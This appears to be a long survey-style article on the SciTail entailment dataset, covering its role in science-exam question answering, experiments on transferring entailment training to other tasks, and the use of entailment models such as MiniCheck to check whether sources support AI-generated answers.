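| No retrieved sentence supported the correct answer | 17 |
| The question was about a scenario or text of its own, so retrieval was unlikely to help | 8 |
| A sentence supported the correct answer, but the model chose another | 4 |
| A sentence supported a wrong answer | 1 |

Only the four questions in the third row are clear failures of the skill that SciTail tests. In one, the search retrieved the fact that distances between Earth and the stars are often measured in light-years, but the model chose astronomical units, which are used for distances within the solar system. Better judgment of single sentences would have fixed at most a handful of these 30 errors, while better retrieval might have fixed more than half. The sample is small and comes from a strong model. In 2018,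 when entailment models were much weaker, misjudged sentences probably caused a larger share of errors.

Multee's contribution to Aristo seems to have been modest. The seven programs other than the RoBERTa program together corrected about 10% of the questions it got wrong. The evidence for entailment is slightly stronger in a smaller combined system. In *Improving Retrieval-Based Question Answering with Deep Inference Models*, Pîrtoacă, Rebedea and Rușeți (2018) used a small neural network to weigh search scores against the scores of several inference models. This system scored over three points higher than their best search-only system. But they had also trained the inference models on multiple-choice questions, so the gain is not due to entailment data alone.

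Over a longer period, SciTail and ARC scores did rise together. GPT-1 and BERT beat the older models on SciTail, and systems built on GPT-1, BERT and RoBERTa also did far better on science exams. This is score transfer in a loose sense, since pretraining on large amounts of text most likely improved both scores. The exam results did not require any work on SciTail, and among models without such pretraining, a higher SciTail score was a poor predictor of a higher ARC score.

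Today's general-purpose language models usually answer ARC questions without a search engine or entailment model, and the strongest get nearly all of the Challenge questions right. These models read each question with all its options before picking one, so they can compare the options directly, which Aristo could not do because it scored each one separately. When asked which of four objects would most likely float, Aristo chose a hard rubber ball over a table tennis ball after finding a sentence about a rubber ball that "would maybe float up".

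## Does training on QA-derived pairs help on other tasks?

SciTail scores may be a poor guide to which model will answer exam questions best, but the dataset's pairs could still be good training data. The ARC results tested score transfer, which means that models with higher benchmark scores also do better on the end task. Training transfer means that a model does better on one task after training on another.

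A dataset can be good for evaluating models but poor for training them, or the reverse. A few hundred well-chosen pairs might rank models reliably but be far too few to train a neural network. SNLI contains clues to the label that inflate scores, yet training on it helped Multee answer OpenBookQA's questions.

Researchers measure training transfer in two ways. In a direct test, they train a model on one dataset and test it on another without further training. In intermediate training, they train a pretrained language model on a source dataset and then on examples of the target task, and compare the result with a model trained without the source dataset. SciTail's best result comes from a direct test, while intermediate training mostly favours elicited pairs.

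### SciTail against SNLI on RTE-5

Yin and colleagues trained their model DEISTE once on SciTail and once on SNLI, and tested both versions on RTE-5, the fifth PASCAL challenge. Always giving the same label scores 50% on this test. The version trained on SciTail scored 60.2%, and the version trained on SNLI scored 46.0%. The best system in the 2009 challenge scored 73.5%.

The SNLI version scored below 50% on both the RTE-5 development set (47.1%) and the test set. Yin and colleagues conclude that it "has not learned anything useful for RTE-5", but a model that had learned nothing relevant should score about 50%. This one may have learned something that led it to wrong answers on RTE-5.

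The difference in the number of labels is one possible reason. SciTail and this version of RTE-5 have two labels and SNLI has three, and Yin and colleagues don't explain how they converted three into two. Suppose a model gives a pair a 40% chance of entailment, 35% of neutral and 25% of contradiction. If the conversion takes the most likely label, the answer is entailment. If it first combines neutral and contradiction, the answer is non-entailment, by 60% to 40%. The choice of conversion could therefore change many answers from the same model.

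SNLI's short captions are also a poor match for the text in the PASCAL challenges, and SciTail's longer web sentences are probably a better one. A version trained on MultiNLI, which has SNLI's labels but more varied text, would have helped separate these explanations. Yin and colleagues tested only DEISTE, which they designed for SciTail.

### Further training reverses the order

A much larger study by Vu, Wang and colleagues, *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (2020), includes some of the same material. Using the smaller version of BERT, they tried each of 33 tasks as intermediate training for every other. One of the tasks, called RTE, combines pairs from four PASCAL challenges, including RTE-5.

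The table shows accuracy on RTE in three settings: with all the data, with only 1,000 RTE examples for the final training, and with only 1,000 examples of both the source and RTE.

| First trained on | Source examples | All data | 1,000 RTE examples | 1,000 of each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | – | 60.6% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 77.6% | 72.8% | 55.5% |
| SNLI | 570,000 | 77.6% | 70.8% | 59.6% |
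| QNLI | 105,000 | 70.4% | 60.3% | 55.7% |
| SciTail | 27,000 | 69.3% | 63.3% | 54.5% |

SciTail helps a good deal, but SNLI helps about twice as much. This suggests that the SNLI version of DEISTE failed on RTE-5 mainly because its labels or text didn't match RTE-5's. Once a model can adjust to the new labels and text, SNLI is the better starting point. The two studies used very different models, so their results are not directly comparable.

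In the last column, which compares the datasets at equal size, SciTail gives no gain, and MultiNLI gives none beyond the variation between runs. But this is a weak test of either dataset, because with 1,000 examples BERT had barely learned the source tasks and so had little to transfer. It scored 38.7% on MultiNLI, where guessing gets about a third right, and 64.1% on SciTail.

Results in the other direction, with SciTail as the target, changed in a similar way. Khot and colleagues reported, without giving figures, that training on SNLI, which they called "out-of-domain", did not improve results on SciTail. With BERT, intermediate training on SNLI raised SciTail accuracy from 93.9% to 95.2%, and MultiNLI raised it to 95.6%. The gains are about 17 and 22 of the 1,304 development pairs and come from single training runs, so they are suggestive at best.

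When BERT gets only 1,000 SciTail pairs, training it on another task first can raise its score much higher, even if that task isn't entailment. Vu and colleagues averaged 20 runs and found 64.1% without intermediate training and 82.9% after SNLI. Training on pairs of duplicate questions from the website Quora gave 88.2%. Semantic tagging, where a model labels single words by their kind of meaning and never compares two texts, gave 83.2%.

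Much of this help probably has little to do with entailment. Without intermediate training, scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 13.6 points. Training first on any of the other 32 tasks raised the average, and 22 of those tasks also reduced the variation. In an earlier experiment, BERT had reached 82.2% with 235 SciTail pairs. The average without intermediate training, 64.1%, therefore seems to be low because some training runs failed, rather than because the model lacked knowledge that SNLI supplied.

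### Yes/no questions

In *BoolQ*, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran a test closer to question answering. They collected 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, such as "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?", and paired each with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. The askers didn't know the answers and had no paragraph in front of them.

The team trained a recurrent network, a kind of model that reads words in order, on various datasets before training it on BoolQ. Several of these came from question answering. For RACE, a set of English exams, they followed SciTail's method and turned each question and answer option into a statement. The table shows accuracy on the development set, averaged over five runs. Always answering "yes" scores 62.17%.

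| First trained on | Examples | BoolQ accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | – | 69.60% |
| MultiNLI | 392,000 | 75.57% |
| MultiNLI without neutral pairs | 262,000 | 74.83% |
| SNLI | 351,000 | 73.16% |
| MultiNLI without entailments | 262,000 | 72.95% |
| MultiNLI without contradictions | 262,000 | 72.85% |
| Natural Questions (choosing the paragraph with the answer) | 93,000 | 72.78% |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 71.36% |
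| SQuAD 2.0 (questions joined to right or wrong answers) | 130,000 | 69.83% |
| RACE | 549,000 | 68.40% |

Training on either elicited dataset gave better results than training on any dataset made from question answering. Size can't fully explain the difference, because RACE was the largest source and the only one that lowered the score. The network answered only 42% of the RACE questions correctly, so it may not have learned enough from them to help on other tasks.

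The labels explain more of the gap between MultiNLI and QNLI. Removing MultiNLI's contradictions lowered the score by 2.7 points, about two-thirds of the gap, while removing the same number of neutral pairs lowered it by only 0.7. Clark, Lee and colleagues suggest that contradictions are MultiNLI's main advantage. This fits the task, because to answer "no" a model usually has to detect that the paragraph rules something out, not just that it fails to support it.

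SciTail's lack of contradictions, which matters little in a multiple-choice exam, would be a disadvantage here. Clark, Lee and colleagues did not test SciTail as a source, but Vu and colleagues found that training on it raised BERT's BoolQ score from 65.7 to 68.3. SNLI, with twenty times as much data, raised it to 68.2. Training on the sentiment of movie reviews raised it to 68.0, so the gain from SciTail may have little to do with learning about evidence.

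### Other kinds of question answering

Vu and colleagues' 33 tasks include 11 question-answering datasets, which allow a broader test of whether training on QA-derived pairs first helps a model answer questions. The first column of scores below is a simple average over the 11 datasets, calculated from Vu and colleagues' results. The other two columns give scores with only 1,000 training examples on NewsQA, whose questions are about news articles, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. All scores are F-measures out of 100.

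| First trained on | Average of 11, all data | NewsQA, 1,000 examples | HotpotQA, 1,000 examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 59.1 | 28.8 | 23.3 |
| MultiNLI | 60.0 | 35.6 | 27.5 |
| SNLI | 59.5 | 36.7 | 24.9 |
| QNLI | 59.7 | 41.5 | 34.3 |
| SciTail | 59.6 | 28.7 | 22.4 |

None of the four sources makes much difference with all the training data, but QNLI is clearly the best of them when there is little. This is the strongest result for a QA-derived dataset in any of these studies. Training on QNLI teaches a model to find the sentence that answers a question, which is most of what it needs to do to mark the answer in a text. The benefit extends beyond questions from SQuAD, QNLI's source, since NewsQA uses different questions and articles.

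Training on SciTail did not help on NewsQA or HotpotQA. Its pairs teach a model to judge a finished statement, which neither task requires. So knowing that a dataset was derived from question answering is not enough to predict which tasks it will help with. None of the 33 tasks is a science exam, where both SciTail's subject matter and the skill it teaches would be relevant.

### Pairing sentences or writing them, at the same cost

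The studies so far compare datasets that differ in size, subject and labels all at once. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, controlled for much of this. They spent the same amount of money on two ways of making pairs from the same kinds of text:

- **Writing:** workers saw a sentence from news or Wikipedia and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, as for MultiNLI.
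- **Pairing:** a program found two similar sentences, and workers only chose the label. One version searched a large collection for similar sentences. Another took sentences matched across two languages and translated the foreign one into English.

Labelling costs less than writing, so the same budget bought more than twice as many paired examples for training, about 6,200 to 6,600 compared with 2,700 written ones. Vania and colleagues then used each set as intermediate training for five other tasks. The table shows the change in average score compared with no intermediate training.

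| Intermediate training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written, news | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Written, Wikipedia | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| Paired by similarity, news | +0.5 | −3.9 |
| Paired by similarity, Wikipedia | +0.9 | −5.3 |
| Paired through translation, Wikipedia | +0.6 | −3.7 |

With BERT, the two methods are about equal. With RoBERTa, a stronger model, training on paired sentences hurt performance substantially. The worst result is due in large part to one task, a test of what pronouns refer to, where the score dropped by 16.3 points. But all three paired sets also lowered RoBERTa's scores on each of the other four tasks, including the question-answering task MultiRC.

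This counts against the idea that separately written texts make better training material, but it counts less strongly against SciTail because the paired sentences were not derived from questions. Each training pair was also labeled by just one worker, while SciTail required four matching votes out of five. Word overlap predicted the label far better in the paired sets than in the written ones, so a model could learn to rely on it. In SciTail, the difference in overlap between the labels is about the same as in SNLI.

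### Cleaner pairs can be worse for training

In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) tested whether removing clues to the label improves training data, using five sets of 8,500 human-written pairs. One set followed MultiNLI's procedure. For the other four, the writers respectively saw a whole paragraph as the premise, edited a copy of the premise, edited a similar sentence, and wrote sentences that had to fit one premise but not another.

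For each dataset, the table shows how well RoBERTa predicted the label from the hypothesis alone, and its average score on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, after intermediate training on that dataset.

| Intermediate training | Hypothesis alone | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 67.3 |
| Standard method | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Paragraph as premise | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| Editing the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 |
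| Editing a similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 |
| Contrasting premises (two labels) | 56.9% | 69.2 |

Editing the premise removed most of the clues but also over half of the benefit. The standard method also did best with XLNet, a rival model, though by smaller margins. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues suggest that an open-ended request makes people more creative, and that the clues are a tolerable side effect. They add that the new methods may still suit evaluation data, which matches the distinction between score transfer and training transfer.

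Most of the gain from the standard method came from two very small tasks. Of the three question-answering tasks in SuperGLUE, only MultiRC improved noticeably, while scores on BoolQ and ReCoRD barely changed.

### Size, labels and subject matter

These results weaken the case that SciTail does worse because it is small. RoBERTa averaged 70.0 on SuperGLUE after training on all 393,000 MultiNLI pairs, and 71.0 after training on a random sample of 8,500. SciTail has nearly three times as many training pairs as that sample. Size probably matters more for weaker models, such as the small BERT that Vu and colleagues used, and it matters for all models below a few thousand pairs.

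More training data can even hurt. *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) reports signs that, during intermediate training, RoBERTa forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. The most useful intermediate tasks in that study were Cosmos QA and HellaSwag, which require complex reasoning. Both also require a model to choose between several possible answers or continuations, which SciTail's pairs do not.

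SciTail's lack of contradictions is a better explanation for yes/no questions, where there is direct evidence from MultiNLI. Subject matter also has some influence. SNLI helped less than MultiNLI on BoolQ, which Clark, Lee and colleagues attribute to SNLI's photo captions. A fairer test of SciTail would compare it with a MultiNLI sample that has the same size and share of neutral pairs and no contradictions, and would include a science exam among the target tasks.

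### Stronger models gain less

Enough of these studies use BoolQ to show how the benefit of training on MultiNLI changed as models improved. The table gives accuracy on the development set.

| Model | Without MultiNLI | With MultiNLI | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recurrent network | 70.3% | 76.2% | 5.9 |
| BERT, large version | 78.1% | 82.2% | 4.1 |
| XLNet | 82.0% | 84.0% | 2.0 |
| RoBERTa | 84.3% | 85.3% | 1.0 |

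The top two rows show the best of five runs and the others show the median of three, so the comparison is rough. Better models also have less room to improve, since human annotators score about 90%. Training on MultiNLI closed around a third of the gap to human accuracy for both the recurrent network and BERT, a quarter for XLNet, and less than a fifth for RoBERTa.

All four models date from 2019 or earlier. The general-purpose models of 2026 are far stronger and can judge entailment from an instruction alone, so if this trend holds, further training on SciTail or similar pairs would probably improve their question answering very little. QNLI's results on NewsQA and HotpotQA suggest that a small model with few examples of its target task has more to gain, provided that the pairs teach the skill the task needs.

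## Can entailment models check the answers that systems give today?

Search assistants today often cite a web page with their answer, and someone has to judge whether the page supports it. An entailment model could do this by treating the page as the premise and a statement made from the answer as the hypothesis. The Answer Validation Exercise posed nearly the same task in 2006. SciTail's hypotheses are almost all true, but a fluent system can give a false answer that sounds right.

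Entailment models can partly check the answers that systems give today. Models trained only on standard benchmarks mostly do this badly, but in 2024 small models trained on text pairs made for the task did it almost as well as GPT-4. By 2025, stronger language models did it better than these small models but cost much more to use.

### From an answer to a pair

Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, used the question "Who plays the bad guy in the Good Place?" to illustrate their method, which has four steps:

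1. A question-answering model marks an answer in a passage, here "Ted Danson".
2. A second model turns the question and answer into the statement "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place".
3. A third model rewrites the sentence containing the answer so that it makes sense alone. It changes "The series" to "The series The Good Place", for example.
4. An entailment model judges whether the rewritten sentence supports the statement.

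Danson is the right answer, but the sentence describes him only as Michael, who welcomes a woman to a heaven-like afterlife. It doesn't mention that Michael is the villain, so the entailment model rejects the answer.

Chen, Choi and Durrett first tried a RoBERTa model trained on the entailment benchmark MultiNLI, where it scored 90.2%. They tested it on SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in their passage. The model accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable questions, and rejected 78.5% of the answers that the question-answering model proposed for unanswerable ones. That is respectable for a model that had never trained on these questions, but it still accepted about a fifth of the answers it should have rejected.

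### Deciding when to withhold an answer

A system can also use the entailment score to decide which questions to answer at all. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, starting with those it is most confident about. Chen, Choi and Durrett combined two probabilities into one confidence score:

confidence = logistic(w₁ × p_answer + w₂ × p_entailment)

Here p_answer is the question-answering model's probability for its answer, p_entailment is the entailment model's probability, and the logistic function converts the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. They set the weights using 100 questions. At 20% coverage, the combination raised the average F-measure over five datasets from 81.6 to 87.1.

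How well the entailment model ranked answers depended heavily on its training data. Models trained only on MultiNLI or on the fact-checking dataset FEVER ranked answers poorly when used alone. Chen, Choi and Durrett made 191,000 training pairs from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. A model trained on these pairs ranked answers about as well as the question-answering model did, and adding MultiNLI pairs gave the best combined system. Pairs made from question answering clearly helped here, unlike in most of the transfer experiments with SciTail.

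### Correct answers without support

Chen, Choi and Durrett examined 300 cases in which their entailment model disagreed with the official answers, 100 from each of three datasets. The table combines some of their categories.

| Reason for the disagreement | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The entailment model misjudged the pair | 51 | 16 | 68 |
| The answer was correct, but the passage did not support it | 23 | 42 | 2 |
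| The support was elsewhere in the passage | 11 | 16 | 4 |
| The dataset wrongly counted the answer as incorrect | 8 | 24 | 17 |
| One of the rewriting steps went wrong | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Fewer than half of the 300 cases are plain mistakes by the entailment model. In one of the others, the question is who developed the central processing unit, and the official answer is John von Neumann. The passage mentions only that he distributed a report on a computer called EDVAC. The answer would earn a point in a quiz, but a user who clicked on the source would find no evidence for it.

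In TriviaQA and Natural Questions, correct answers that the passage doesn't support are common because the passages come from a search. Such answers are rare in SQuAD 2.0, whose question writers had the passage in front of them. So when question writers haven't seen the passage, a correct answer is weak evidence that the passage supports it.

This also means that some of the 191,000 training pairs are probably mislabelled, because Chen, Choi and Durrett labelled a pair as entailment whenever the answer was correct, whether or not the premise supported it. SciTail avoids this problem because people judged every sentence.

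### Premises longer than a sentence

Most sources are longer than one sentence. Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, proposed that premise length is a main reason entailment models had been so little use in applications. Premises in MultiNLI average 22 words, passages in RACE's English exams average 271, and the news articles in the paper's tests of summaries average over 500.

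They converted four multiple-choice reading datasets into entailment pairs, trained a RoBERTa model on each, and tested the models on datasets they had not trained on. For summaries, the models judged whether an article supports a sentence from a machine-written summary. The score for this task is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported sentences, so a program that always gives the same verdict gets 50%.

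| Test | Guessing | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on RACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiRC (reading questions) | 50.0% | 60.6% | 77.4% |
| DREAM (questions on dialogues) | 33.3% | 67.8% | 83.6% |
| CosmosQA (common-sense questions) | 33.3% | 38.1% | 73.6% |
| News summaries (balanced accuracy) | 50.0% | 51.9% | 86.6% |

The MultiNLI model correctly labeled 93.4% of MultiNLI's development pairs when using two labels, but it did barely better than guessing on summaries. Splitting each article into sentences and combining the scores raised its score on summaries to 69.9%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the long input.

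Length can't be the whole explanation, though. MultiRC's passages are more than twice as long as DREAM's, but the model trained on DREAM did better than the one trained on MultiRC on both RACE (65.0% against 58.0%) and CosmosQA (61.0% against 43.7%). RACE also has by far the most questions of the four datasets. The models trained on converted exams learned by comparing the answer options for each question, which is good practice for the three multiple-choice tests in the table. The summary test doesn't give them that advantage, and its scores do rise with the length of the training passages.

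Chen, Choi and Durrett trained a model on full passages, as Mishra and colleagues had, and found that it did much worse than their own model, which uses single rewritten sentences. Most of the difference came from SQuAD 2.0 and an adversarial version of SQuAD, where a small change to the question or passage can leave the answer unsupported. However, rewriting a sentence can't bring in facts that appear later in the passage.

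### Checking answers that come with a source

In *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022), a system receives a question and must return both an answer and a Wikipedia paragraph that supports it. Five people then judge whether they can understand the answer and whether the paragraph fully supports it, and the majority decides.

The researchers also had an entailment model make the same judgment. They used an 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5, trained on six datasets including SciTail, SNLI and MultiNLI. For four of the systems they tested, the table shows the share of answers that matched the official answer exactly and the share that the paragraph supported.

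| How the system works | Exact match | Supported, according to the model | Supported, according to people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Searches by meaning, then answers | 41.1% | 66.3% | 65.5% |
| Answers, then searches by meaning | 49.5% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Answers, then searches by matching words | 39.5% | 41.9% | 48.6% |
| Names a web page from memory | 50.1% | 41.5% | 46.0% |

The system with the most exact matches had the least support for its answers. Across all the systems tested, exact match correlated with human judgments of support at only 0.45, while the entailment model's scores correlated with them at 0.96.

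The second figure sounds almost too good, and for single answers the correlation was much lower. Both can hold at once. Suppose that a model wrongly rejects 20% of supported answers and wrongly accepts 20% of unsupported ones. If the true share of supported answers is *p*, the model will report

0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

This is a straight line, so the model's scores would rank systems perfectly and have a correlation of 1 with the true scores, even though a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. An entailment model can therefore be good enough for comparing two search assistants but not for deciding whether to trust a particular answer. Bohnet and colleagues also advise against drawing strong conclusions from individual scores.

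Still, when the best system used the model to choose among 50 retrieved paragraphs, the share of its answers that people judged to be supported rose from 65.5% to 71.4%.

SciTail's pairs are still used this way. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a baseline that detects unsupported answers with a T5 model trained on the same six datasets. SciTail is only a small part of that mixture, and nobody seems to have measured how much it contributes to such a model.

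### LLM-AggreFact and MiniCheck

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a family of small checking models and a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. The benchmark combines ten datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. Most of the claims are sentences that language models wrote in summaries or in answers to questions.

The table compares SciTail with three collections drawn from system outputs. The last row is the citation benchmark from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), for which Leung, Lumer and colleagues planted factual errors and unsuitable sources in a long report.

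| Collection | Hypothesis | Premise | Partial support | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| SciTail (test set) | Correct exam answer | Retrieved sentence | Left out | 40% |
| Attributed question answering | A system's answer | Paragraph the system returned | Counts as unsupported | 26–66%, by system |
| LLM-AggreFact (test sets) | Mostly sentences by language models | Source, cited or retrieved documents | Counts as unsupported | 23–90%, by dataset |
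| Citation benchmark | Claims in a report, some with planted errors | Cited web page | Pass or fail | 18% |

SciTail left out partial support, which matters here because in many real errors the source supports most of a claim but the system has added or changed one detail. Leung and colleagues give the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a *finite* sum, with a citation to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum.

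The small MiniCheck models were trained on artificial examples of this problem. GPT-3.5 split each human-written claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when read together, and then wrote a document containing all the sentences. That document and the claim form a supported pair. A new document written without one of the sentences usually forms an unsupported pair with the same claim. The two documents differ by a single piece of evidence, so the supported and unsupported cases are much closer to each other than SciTail's rules allowed.

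The table gives balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact and the cost of checking its 13,000 test claims.

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| T5, trained on mixed entailment data | 11 billion | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| Flan-T5, trained on ANLI | 770 million | 61.4% | $0.24 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5 version) | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
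| Claude 3 Opus | – | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | – | 75.3% | $107 |

The T5 model in the first row is apparently the one that Bohnet and colleagues used. MiniCheck is less than a tenth of its size and scored almost 14 points higher, after training on 14,000 artificial pairs and 21,000 from ANLI. Without the artificial pairs, MiniCheck scored only 59.9%. Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset raised the T5 model's score only to 62.9%, so a badly placed threshold was not its main problem.

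T5 did well on one of the ten datasets, Reveal, where it scored 87.2%, almost the same as GPT-4's 87.8%. Reveal's documents average about 100 words and its claims average 11. On one set of news summaries, with documents of about 370 words, T5 scored 52.3%. Standard entailment data seems to prepare a model reasonably well for short texts, though T5 was 11 points behind GPT-4 on another dataset with equally short documents.

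Balanced accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, doesn't show how the base rate affects the reliability of a checker's warnings. If a checker correctly classifies 75% of both supported and unsupported claims, about 91% of its warnings would be correct on Reveal, where 77% of the claims are unsupported, but only 25% would be correct on another set of news summaries, where 10% are unsupported. As systems make fewer errors, a checker has to become more accurate to keep the same share of its warnings correct.

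### Small checkers against general language models

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, compared 12 language models with a larger, seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. Their 1,749 examples came from 14 datasets, including most of LLM-AggreFact. They found that 117 labels (6.7%) were wrong and 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. The table shows the average of the F-measures for the two labels, before and after they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples.

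| Checker | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion), trained for reasoning | 70.8 | 82.9 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion) | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 59.0 | 67.2 |

MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the nine models. It did worst on claims that require several steps of reasoning. The language models improved in nearly every case when their instructions included nine worked examples, which suggests that part of the task is learning how annotators separate supported claims from unsupported ones.

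The cleaning may have favoured the language models somewhat. People inspected an example only if at least one of four language models disagreed with its label and gave convincing reasons, so they could not find errors that all four models shared with the official label. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the comparison, but other language models may well make the same errors. People confirmed each correction, so the new labels are probably better than the old ones, but the size of the change in ranking is less certain.

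The task is still hard for more recent language models. Leung and colleagues tested eight, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 624 claims with citations. The models' F-measures for judging whether the cited page supports the claim ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and all the confidence intervals overlapped. The highest-scoring model cost about 49 times as much per decision as the lowest-scoring one. The study did not include a dedicated entailment model, so it can't show whether one would have scored as well. Two of the eight models had helped to produce the labels, although a person reviewed every decision.

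Dedicated checkers remain attractive mainly because a single answer can require many checks. *MiniCheck* counts 26 to 41 separate facts in a biography of 110 to 150 words, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 entailment checks. *ThinknCheck* (2026) also cites privacy, since a company can run a small model on its own computers. Its checker has one billion parameters and writes a short explanation before each verdict.

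Even without an explanation, a verdict about one claim and one source is easier to inspect than a general confidence score, because the user can read both texts. *MiniCheck* acknowledges that its models don't show which part of a long claim failed. Splitting the claim into single facts would help, at two to four times the cost, but it did not make the verdicts more accurate. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points from splitting, and the best MiniCheck model lost 1.4.

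General entailment models do worst on specialised texts. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested whether models could recognise when a passage from a French court decision applies a particular legal rule without naming it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, an off-the-shelf entailment model scored 0.07. Further training on the task raised its score to 0.35, still below the 0.41 of a simple method based on word frequencies. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), entailment scores for 51 summaries of clinical trials had a correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings of faithfulness.

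The choice of checker can also change which system looks best. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) found that entailment models and language models ranked the same systems differently, though both kinds of checker rated the systems' statements as unreliable. Entailment models made it practical to compare every pair of statements, while language models could use the whole reference text.

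### Support is partial, depends on context and is open to dispute

*MiniCheck* gives an example of partial support. A language model's summary of an interview said that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert agrees with the airlines about weather but not about labour. The source therefore supports most of the summary, but not the suggestion that experts disagree about weather. A checker with two labels has to call the whole sentence unsupported, the same label it would give a sentence with no support at all.

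The checker could instead score answers on a scale, and language models used as judges sometimes do so even when asked only to pass or fail an answer. Leung and colleagues asked six models for pass-or-fail decisions, and in 29% of the cases where the models disagreed, at least one gave a score of 0.5. A scale would describe the airline summary better, but a system that must show or withhold an answer still needs a cut-off.

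Missing context causes a different kind of error. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes an entailment model that was given the premise "However, it was not implemented until 1998" and the hypothesis that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The model's output was "neutral", which was reasonable because only the previous sentence shows what "it" refers to. Adding the surrounding text often pushed the input over the model's limit of 512 tokens, or word pieces. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) notes that entailment models are still typically trained on single-sentence premises.

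People also disagree about what a source supports, even after careful reading. In the study by Seo and colleagues, two annotators spent about four minutes on each of the 344 suspicious examples and at first agreed on only 52.4% of them. Many of the ambiguous cases depend on what the reader knows or is willing to assume. A football report that mentions "United" supports a claim about the "Red Devils" only for a reader who knows that both names refer to Manchester United. Other cases involve rounding, such as a claim that says 1,000 when the document gives 1000.3.

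These disputes limit what we can conclude from a checker's score. On the 159 ambiguous examples, o1 scored 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9, both far below chance. The scores are this low largely because of how the examples were chosen. In each one, language models had disagreed with the official label and people had found the models' reasons at least arguable. MiniCheck may have scored higher only because it had learned the annotators' habits better.

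### Do entailment benchmarks still separate models?

Developers could choose a checker without collecting new data if the standard benchmarks could identify good ones. To do that, the benchmarks would first have to distinguish between current models, and *Lost in Inference* found that they mostly did in 2024. It tested three Llama and three Mistral models on five entailment benchmarks. With a few worked examples, larger models clearly beat smaller ones on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was αNLI, which asks for the more likely explanation of two events. On that benchmark, the Llama model with 70 billion parameters did as well as the one with 405 billion.

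High scores were harder to interpret. The study examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama model had labelled incorrectly, and all were ambiguous to some degree. In one, the premise is that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. Of 100 people, 69 chose contradiction and 31 chose neutral, as the model had.

The study also rescored the models on a set of MultiNLI pairs with 100 human judgments each. Using the majority's choice instead of the original label changed 32% of the labels and raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score from 57.7% to 67.5%. For pairs like these, a model's ranking can depend on which label is used. The study suggests comparing the model's probabilities with the spread of human judgments. Larger models came closer to that spread, but the judgments of two groups of people were still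 much closer to each other than any model's probabilities were to human judgments.

All six were base models, which had not had the further training that turns them into assistants. The models of 2026 are considerably stronger. The study did not include SciTail, which by 2020 had little room left to distinguish between models.

A benchmark that separates models might still not rank them by how well they check answers. No published study seems to have correlated standard entailment scores with checking accuracy across a range of models. The available cases are discouraging. The MultiNLI models of Chen, Choi and Durrett and of Mishra and colleagues both scored above 90% on their own benchmark, but the first was a poor verifier when used alone and the second was close to guessing on summaries. Two examples can't establish a pattern, and both models date from 2021 or earlier. Researchers could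 settle the question fairly cheaply by running a few dozen models on SciTail, MultiNLI and LLM-AggreFact with the same instructions and comparing the rankings.
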